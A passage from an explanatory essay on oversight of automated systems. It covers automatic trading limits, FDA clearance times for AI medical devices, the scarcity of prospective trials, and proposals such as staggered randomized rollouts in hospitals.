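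In fast trading, people react too slowly to be the main safeguard, as Knight Capital's losses showed, so an automatic limit has to stop the orders first. People are more useful for deciding when it is safe to resume trading.

### Do the rules delay good tools or let weak ones through?

The MASAI trial took nearly five years to produce its main result, and by then a newer version of the software was available. If every update needed such a trial, patients would always get old software. Delay also harms people, such as those who lose their sight while waiting for an eye specialist.

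But that is an argument against requiring long trials for everything, which American regulators don't do. AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from application to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs. That figure doesn't include the time companies spend preparing applications or account for the tools they never develop because of the cost. Still, a wait of under five months is weak evidence that the FDA is a major obstacle for most AI devices.

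The evidence that weak tools can get through is stronger, because few companies have published prospective trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the expense of trials and investors who reward clearance more than proof of benefit. They also argue that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence, though Medicare and Medicaid had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices by mid-2024. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes their proposals, which include registered prospective trials before clearance for all medium- and high-risk devices, and payment that depends on proven benefit.

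Requiring a trial for every medium-risk device would be excessive, because the category includes simple measuring tools whose results a doctor can check. A trial is much easier to justify for software that sends patients home without a doctor's review, because a mistake may stay hidden for years. For tools in between, a hospital group could install the software at half its sites, chosen at random, and compare results between the two halves before installing it at the rest. Some patients would get it early, and the others would not have to wait for a separate trial to begin.
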